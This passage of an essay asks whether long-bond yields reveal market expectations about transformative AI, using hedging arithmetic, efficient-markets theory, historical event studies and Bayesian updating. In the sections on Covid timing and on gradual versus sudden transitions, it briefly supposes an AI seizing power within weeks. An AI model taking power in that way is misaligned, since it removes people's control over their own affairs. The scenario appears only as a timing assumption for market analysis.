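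Shorting long bonds should do better than any stock if investors come to expect extinction. They would then value distant company profits as little as distant bond payments, so share prices would fall, possibly by a great deal. The short seller would gain, though perhaps with little time left to spend the money. People who mainly fear extinction therefore can't simply replace the short with AI stocks, which pay off in a different future.

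### The short position as a hedge

A commenter on the 2023 post suggested that shorting bonds might work better as a small addition to a portfolio of AI stocks than as the main bet. The reason is that higher interest rates lower the value of future earnings, and investors expect AI companies to earn most of their profits many years from now.

A standard formula shows the size of the effect. If a company's dividends grow at a steady rate g, its shares are worth:

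price = D / (k − g)

If shareholders demand an annual return of 8% and dividends grow 5% a year indefinitely, shares cost 33 times next year's dividend. If interest rates then rise by one percentage point and shareholders demand 9%, the price falls by 25%, to 25 times the dividend. The same rise in the 30-year Treasury yield earns a short seller about 13%, so an investor would have to short $190 of bonds to fully offset the loss on $100 of shares.

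The hedge worked this way between the end of July and late October 2023, when the 30-year yield rose by about one percentage point and the S&P 500 fell by about 10%. A short position in long bonds gained roughly 14%. Higher yields worried stock investors again in the summer of 2026, when real yields in major economies reached their highest levels in more than a decade, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026).

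If rates rise because investors expect faster growth, shares in the company may not need a hedge. When the discount rate (k) and the company's growth rate (g) both rise by one point, the share price doesn't change. Shorting bonds is useful when rates rise but the company's prospects don't improve. This could happen if deficits push up rates, or if AI makes the economy grow while competitors take the profits.

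The hedge is much worse against a collapse of the AI boom. On 4 December, technology shares in the S&P 500 lost more than 3.8% and investors bought government bonds for safety, which pushed the 10-year yield down to 5.02%. A weak jobs report that day also lowered yields. Someone who owned AI stocks and was short Treasuries lost money on both. Stocks and yields also fell together during the CoreWeave scare in October, and on a far larger scale in 2008 and 2020.

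| What happens | AI stocks | Short position in long bonds |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies prosper but yields stay the same | Gain | Small loss from carry |
| Deficits or inflation push up yields | Probable loss | Gain |
| The AI boom collapses | Large loss | Probable loss |
| Investors come to expect explosive growth | Gain if the companies keep the profits | Gain if yields follow the Ramsey rule |
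| Investors come to expect extinction | Loss | Gain, if there is time to use it |

An investor who already owns a lot of AI stock is probably most worried about the third row, where the short makes things worse. Cash or ordinary government bonds would help more in that case. The short better suits someone who expects AI to succeed but fears that rising rates will hurt their shares before then.

Shorting long bonds for protection has made money since 2023. An investor who put $100 into the S&P 500 in January 2023 and also shorted $30 of long bonds would have about $204, compared with $196 from the stocks alone. At current rates, the same $30 short costs about 54 cents a year if yields don't change.

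## Whether efficient-markets reasoning applies

Short sellers have made money since 2023 mostly for reasons other than AI, so their profits don't show whether investors have judged AI correctly. Chow and colleagues start by assuming that investors probably have. They describe a market price as a best guess that is almost certainly wrong, although nobody knows whether it is too low or too high. On this view, low real yields are a forecast that transformative AI is probably decades away.

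### A price can be hard to beat and still be wrong

Calling a price "efficient" can mean two things. It can mean that the price is hard to beat, so nobody can expect to profit from trading against it after costs. It can also mean that the price is accurate, so nobody could make a better forecast from the available information. The second claim implies the first, but a price can be hard to beat without being accurate.

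Most of the familiar evidence for market efficiency shows that prices are hard to beat. *The efficient markets hypothesis*, a text on behavioural finance, cites research finding that about three-quarters of mutual funds do worse than the S&P 500 in a given year, and more than 80% do worse over ten years. This is a good reason to doubt that a fund manager can pick shares, but it doesn't show whether the S&P 500 itself was at the right level.

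A bond example shows how one of the two claims can be true while the other is false. Suppose the 30-year yield ought to be one percentage point higher, and other investors will slowly realise this. A short seller needs yields to rise by about 0.12 points a year to cover the cost of holding the position. If the correction takes more than about eight years, even investors who know the yield is too low will lose money by shorting the bond, so they don't short it and the yield stays too low.

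The market with the wrong yield is efficient by the standard that Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the efficient market hypothesis, considers more sensible. In *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991), he calls the claim that prices reflect all information "surely false", because trading and research cost money. He prefers a weaker version, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it stops being worth the cost.

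Fama also discusses a model in which share prices drift far from their true value and take years to return. If a share is 20% too expensive and 2% of the gap closes each month, the owner loses about 0.4% a month on average. That loss is almost impossible to detect when the price routinely moves by 5% or more. Researchers who looked only at monthly returns would conclude that the market was working well.

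Economists therefore looked for reversals over longer periods. Fama and Kenneth French found strong ones over three to five years in US share prices from 1926 to 1985, but these disappeared when they left out the years before 1941. Sixty years contain only 12 separate five-year periods, too few to tell whether prices are accurate over periods that long.

There is even less evidence for 30-year real yields. The US Treasury first sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds in 1998, so none has matured yet. Chow and colleagues would like to see tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons.

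### The joint-hypothesis problem

Judging whether a price properly reflects information requires a theory of what the price should be. Any test of market efficiency therefore also tests that theory, and if prices differ from what the theory predicts, either investors or the theory could be wrong. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem and concludes that nobody can test market efficiency by itself.

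The problem is serious for anyone inferring an AI forecast from bond yields. The real 30-year yield has risen by 1.7 percentage points since the end of 2022. If investors had ignored AI in 2022 and nothing else had changed since, that rise would correspond in Chow and colleagues' model to a little under a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

If AI accounts for only a fifth of the rise, as analysts at ING estimate, the implied chance falls below 10%. And if good news about AI lowers yields, as some models predict, higher yields could mean that investors have become less optimistic about it. All of these readings assume that investors use their information perfectly, and they differ only in the theory that connects AI to yields.

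The joint-hypothesis problem matters less for very short timelines. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years should add 13 percentage points to the yield, so small errors in the model can't explain current yields. The model would have to be wrong about something basic, such as whether bond buyers expect to share in the growth.

Fama thinks event studies, which measure how prices move around news, give the most direct evidence on efficiency. If a share falls by 12% within hours of an accident, the theory used to estimate its normal daily return hardly matters. The closest equivalent for AI is Andrews and Farboodi's study, which found that yields fell around model releases. This suggests that investors respond to AI news, but it doesn't show whether they respond correctly.

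### Prices contain information only if gathering it pays

If prices reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody would have a reason to pay for research, but without research, prices couldn't reflect its results. Grossman and Stiglitz modeled this puzzle in their 1980 paper *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*.

In the model, traders can hold a safe asset or a risky one whose return is:

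u = θ + ε

Any trader can learn θ (theta) by paying a research cost c, but nobody can learn ε (epsilon) in advance. Those who have paid buy more of the risky asset when θ is high, which raises its price. The others watch the price and try to work out θ from it. They can't do so exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies for unrelated reasons. Traders keep paying for research until it no longer leaves them better off than those who simply watch the price. At that point, the share of the variation in θ that the price reveals is:

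I = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here a is the traders' risk aversion, and n, the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, measures how much the research reveals. If the formula gives a negative number, nobody does the research and the price contains no information about θ.

Suppose that research on AI could predict 2% of the variation in bond returns over the next year, and that traders have a risk aversion of 3, as in the earlier calculation of position sizes.

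| Cost of the research, as a share of the trader's wealth | Share of the findings that the price reveals |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 71% |
| 0.2% | 41% |
| 0.3% | 11% |
| 0.34% or more | None |

A fund with $1 billion would be willing to spend up to about $3.4 million a year on information, enough to pay for a small research team. Forming a view on AI can cost far less, because people debate it in public for free. So if cost were the only obstacle, bond yields should reflect most of what informed people believe about AI.

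But the model assumes that traders collect their profit next period and can enjoy it. If bonds reprice only after money has stopped mattering, a correct forecast earns nothing useful, and trading on it isn't worthwhile even if the research was free. Yields would then be the same whether informed people expected AI in five years or in fifty. Low yields are therefore evidence about AI only to the extent that someone who was right about it could have profited while money still mattered.

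### The case that efficiency applies

The strongest reason to expect accurate yields is the amount of money at stake. A three-percentage-point error in long-term yields would be worth more than $800 billion in the US Treasury market alone. Real interest rates also affect the value of shares, property and almost every other asset that produces income over time. Chow and colleagues think it unlikely that professional investors would overlook an error of that size in some of the world's most heavily traded securities. They also give two examples of investors working out something the public didn't know.

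In 1954, the economist Armen Alchian wanted to know which metal fuelled America's new hydrogen bombs. His colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, wouldn't tell him. He looked up which companies produced the likely metals, compared their share prices and concluded that it was lithium. He wrote a paper about this, but RAND made him withdraw it.

According to Chow and colleagues, lithium producers' shares rose 461% after the announcement of the tests, even though the public had no information about lithium's role. Newhard (2014) reconstructed Alchian's study in *The stock market speaks* and found that 461% was the Lithium Corporation of America's gain for the whole of 1954. Its shares rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 just before the first American test of a lithium-fuelled bomb on 1 March 1954. They reached $13.125 three weeks later and $28.75 at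 the end of December. The three other metal producers in the comparison rose by 61% to 64% over the year.

The public also had some information. On 28 January 1954, the Wall Street Journal described lithium as the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and named the company as one of three producers. Demand for lithium in grease and ceramics was also growing. Struby (2024) repeated Alchian's analysis with more rigorous tests in *Explosive returns* and confirmed his result, though the result depends somewhat on which period is treated as normal. The example still shows that an outsider could learn a military secret from share prices, but some investors may have learned about lithium from the newspaper.

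The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Four large companies had built or serviced most of the shuttle. Within 13 minutes, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in one of them, Morton Thiokol, because so many people wanted to sell its shares. Morton Thiokol's shares ended the day down 11.9%, while those of the other three fell 2% to 3.3%. More than four months later, a presidential commission blamed the seals in Morton Thiokol's booster rockets.

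*Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016), a sceptical blog post, suggests that Morton Thiokol may have fallen further because it depended more on the shuttle. Maloney and Mulherin (2003) had already considered this explanation in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*. NASA provided 18% of Morton Thiokol's sales, compared with 9% to 12% for the other contractors, which would explain a fall of about 4.5%. They also found that the disaster later cost the company about $200 million in settlements, repairs and lost contracts, almost exactly the market value it had lost that day. Analysts at several brokerages had called the fall an overreaction.

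Traders stood to gain very little from correctly singling out Morton Thiokol. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that those who sold its shares before the halt avoided at most $113,575 in total losses. Buying the other three companies' shares as they fell and selling at the close would have earned less than the stock market did that day. This counts against the view that only large profits can bring information into prices.

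But the information already existed, so nobody had to pay for research. Morton Thiokol's engineers had recommended postponing the launch because of the cold. We don't know whether any of them traded, since Maloney and Mulherin couldn't identify who brought the information to the market. Whoever traded on it could spend the proceeds the same week, and lithium investors made their money within a year. Neither example involved a forecast decades ahead, or an event after which the profit might be worthless.

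### Whether traders have a view on transformative AI at all

The most popular objection in the comments on the 2023 post was that prices can reflect only what traders have thought about. Traders who forecast a company's revenue write reports on its products and managers, and the ones who do this well get more money to invest. The commenter doubted that anything similar happened with AI and interest rates, and predicted that trading firms' internal messages would contain no estimates of when transformative AI might arrive.

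Others replied that it hardly matters whether traders have considered AI. A trader who has never considered it forgoes as much profit as one who has considered it and got it wrong, and people have a strong incentive to look for important possibilities that everyone else has ignored. This is a good argument if there is a profit to be made, but traders lose nothing by ignoring AI if the profit would come too late to be useful.

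Chow and his co-authors also named two prominent investors who had thought about transformative AI. Masayoshi Son raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund because he expected superintelligence to arrive by 2047, and the fund manager Cathie Wood expected human-level AI within 6 to 12 years. But both are known for buying shares in technology companies, and an investor can have a firm view on AI without betting on it in the bond market.

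Another commenter thought that some investors might have estimated the probability of transformative AI over the next five or ten years, but that almost none had done so over 30 years. Few of them expect to forecast that far ahead better than chance. If so, the long bond's yield would reflect investors' considered views about the early 2030s, but little more than habit for the 2040s.

It has become harder since 2023 to believe that investors have never heard of the idea, given that Anthropic's prospectus warned them about human extinction. The question now is whether anyone has a reason to factor such warnings into prices. A reader commenting on a companion post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that clients pay professional traders to choose investments, not to find out whether the world has a 1% or a 10% chance of ending so that clients can decide whether to spend their savings.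 The reader concluded that we should expect share prices, but not interest rates, to be efficient.

### Who sets yields

Defenders of efficiency often point out that not everyone has to be well informed, because a few rich and confident traders can correct a price. A simple calculation shows how much these traders would need. If all investors are equally cautious and equally sure of their views, and don't learn from the price, their influence depends on how much capital they have:

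change in yields = believers' share of capital × change they think is justified

Investors who expect transformative AI and think yields should be three percentage points higher would raise them by 0.03 points if they held 1% of the capital, and by 0.3 points if they held 10%.

Grossman and Stiglitz give two reasons why a small group might have more influence than this. First, traders with more precise information take larger positions. If the believers' forecasts of next year's price had a tenth of the usual variance, their 1% of the capital would count for about 9%. Second, other traders may notice that yields have moved, suspect that someone has better information, and trade the same way. In the model, if informed traders' information is nearly perfect, their share can shrink almost to zero while the price becomes more and more informative.

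That condition doesn't hold for AI. Even someone certain that AI will arrive in 2034 doesn't know when other investors will react, so they have to keep their position fairly small. Also, uninformed traders who see yields rise by 0.03 points will assume the cause is inflation or the deficit.

Jakob expected informed traders to stay out of the market and so concluded that yields would move only if tens of millions of people saved less. Interest rates would then reflect the views of the upper middle class in America and Europe more than those of the best-informed investors.

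The number of people needed to move interest rates depends on whether their spending is compared with the world's balance sheets or with its yearly saving. By Jakob's figures, the world saves between a quarter and a third of its GDP each year, or roughly $25 trillion to $33 trillion. If 1,000 billionaires spent an extra $1 trillion, that would be tiny compared with the world's $500 trillion balance sheets, but it would be 3% to 4% of a year's saving. To have the same effect, 30 million ordinary savers would each have to save about $33,000 less. A change of that size could plausibly affect interest rates while it lasted, so rich people count for more than Jakob's estimate suggests.

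Chow and colleagues similarly describe asset prices as reflecting an average of investors weighted by wealth. But Jakob is probably right that very few billionaires could find an extra $1 billion worth of things they wanted each year. Unless they gave the money away, billionaires would keep saving most of their income even if they were sure AI was near.

### Whether markets reacted late to Covid-19

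Both sides in the comments also used the start of the Covid-19 pandemic as a test of market efficiency. Some recalled friends who saw the danger weeks before share prices fell, while others thought investors reacted at about the right time. This timing comes from the commenters' own accounts.

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | In a forecasting tournament, one participant gives Covid-19 more than a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people |
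| 26 January | A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that people should worry about the virus |
| 6 February | A journalist's household discusses what to buy in case they can't leave home for weeks |
| 16–17 February | Researchers debate on Twitter how far the virus will spread |
| 20 February | US share prices begin to fall sharply |
| 21 February | For the first time, at least three countries besides China each report ten or more new cases in a day |
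| 12 March | The wider public has caught up |

The journalist in the table called the delay until 20 February a clear case of markets doing worse than the people around her. Some people who saw the crash coming bought put options and made large profits, which shouldn't be easy in an efficient market.

Another commenter had also thought the market reacted late, until they found a detailed timeline of cases. Share prices started to fall just as it became clear that the virus was spreading outside China, and they kept falling as it reached more countries. In late January, even the worried commenters had thought that governments would probably contain it. It is also easy to remember the friends who were right and forget the false alarms.

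Another reader asked what the right reaction would have been. Someone who bought the S&P 500 on 20 February 2020 was about 20% ahead three years later. Investors may have been too calm in early February, or they may have panicked in March. We can't tell without a theory of what shares were worth, which is the joint-hypothesis problem again.

By the account least favorable to investors, they were 25 days behind the forum post. They were still three weeks ahead of the general public, and early short sellers had plenty of time to spend their profits. A 25-day delay would make almost no difference if AI transformed the economy over ten years, but it could leave short sellers almost no time to use their profits if an AI seized power within a month of the first clear warning.

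### Gradual and sudden transitions

Efficient-markets reasoning may apply only if the transition is gradual. Several years of accelerating growth would give short sellers time to be paid while money was still useful, so they would have a reason to act early, and low yields would be evidence that no such transition was close. If AI seized power within weeks, short sellers would not have that time, so yields could stay low until it happened.

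Yields are informative only if enough investors notice the transition while money still matters and respond by selling bonds. The speed of the transition doesn't settle whether they will. Yudkowsky's asteroid would strike suddenly, but bonds could reprice years earlier. A slow transition might go unnoticed if each step looked like ordinary technological progress. It could also be obvious to everyone and still lower yields, if most of the gains went to people who don't hold bonds.

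The amount of warning investors get also limits how far ahead we can infer anything from yields. Suppose investors would typically recognise a gradual transition two years before it happened. Low yields at the end of 2026 would then be good evidence against such a transition before the end of 2028. They would be almost no evidence against one in 2035, because yields would be low in 2026 even if it were coming.

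### How far a believer should defer

An investor who thinks the trade is unprofitable because yields are accurate can consistently treat low yields as strong evidence that transformative AI isn't near. Chow and colleagues lean towards this conclusion. But an investor who rejects the trade because others would notice AI's approach too late can't treat low yields as strong evidence, since yields would then be low whether or not AI was near.

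Ordinary trading costs are a less serious problem than profits that arrive too late, which can leave bond yields with no forecast of transformative AI at all. Costs make the forecast less precise. They can leave an error of about one percentage point uncorrected for eight years, so it is hard to tell a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 from no chance. But they can't keep an error of 13 points from being corrected if investors would notice it in time.

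The connection between profit and evidence can be put into numbers. Let q be the yearly chance that investors reprice bonds if transformative AI really is near, and suppose that they never do so if it isn't. If someone starts with a probability p that AI is near and sees no repricing for four years, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of:

p(1 − q)⁴ / (p(1 − q)⁴ + 1 − p)

The table applies this to the period since the 2023 post. As before, a short position gains 32% in a repricing and loses 1.8% in a year without one.

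| Yearly chance of repricing if AI is near (q) | Expected yearly profit for someone who is 50% confident, as a share of the position | Their confidence after four years | Confidence of someone who started at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.5% | 48% | 89% |
| 10% | −0.1% | 40% | 86% |
| 20% | +1.6% | 29% | 79% |
| 40% | +5.0% | 11% | 54% |

The more attractive the trade was at the start, the more its failure to pay off should change the believer's mind. A believer who put q at 40% had an excellent trade, but after four years without a payoff they should have serious doubts, even if they began 90% sure of their view. If they had put q at 2%, they would have had no reason to short bonds and would have learned almost nothing from the wait.

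These figures probably overstate how much a believer should defer to the market. They are based on the assumption that none of the rise in real yields since 2023 was due to AI, but even ING attributes some of it to AI. They are also based on the assumption that investors were as likely to reprice bonds in 2023 as they would be shortly before the transition. If most of the chance of repricing falls in the last year or two before the transition, the years since 2023 were a weak test of any forecast that puts it in the 2030s.

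Chow and colleagues present bond yields as an outside view to combine with more detailed forecasts of how AI will develop, without asking anyone to defer to yields completely. A believer in transformative AI who has good evidence about the technology itself can reasonably give yields much less weight than that evidence, but should be able to give an estimate of q. If they expect other investors to catch up within a few years, they have a reason to short bonds now, but each year that this doesn't happen should make them less confident.
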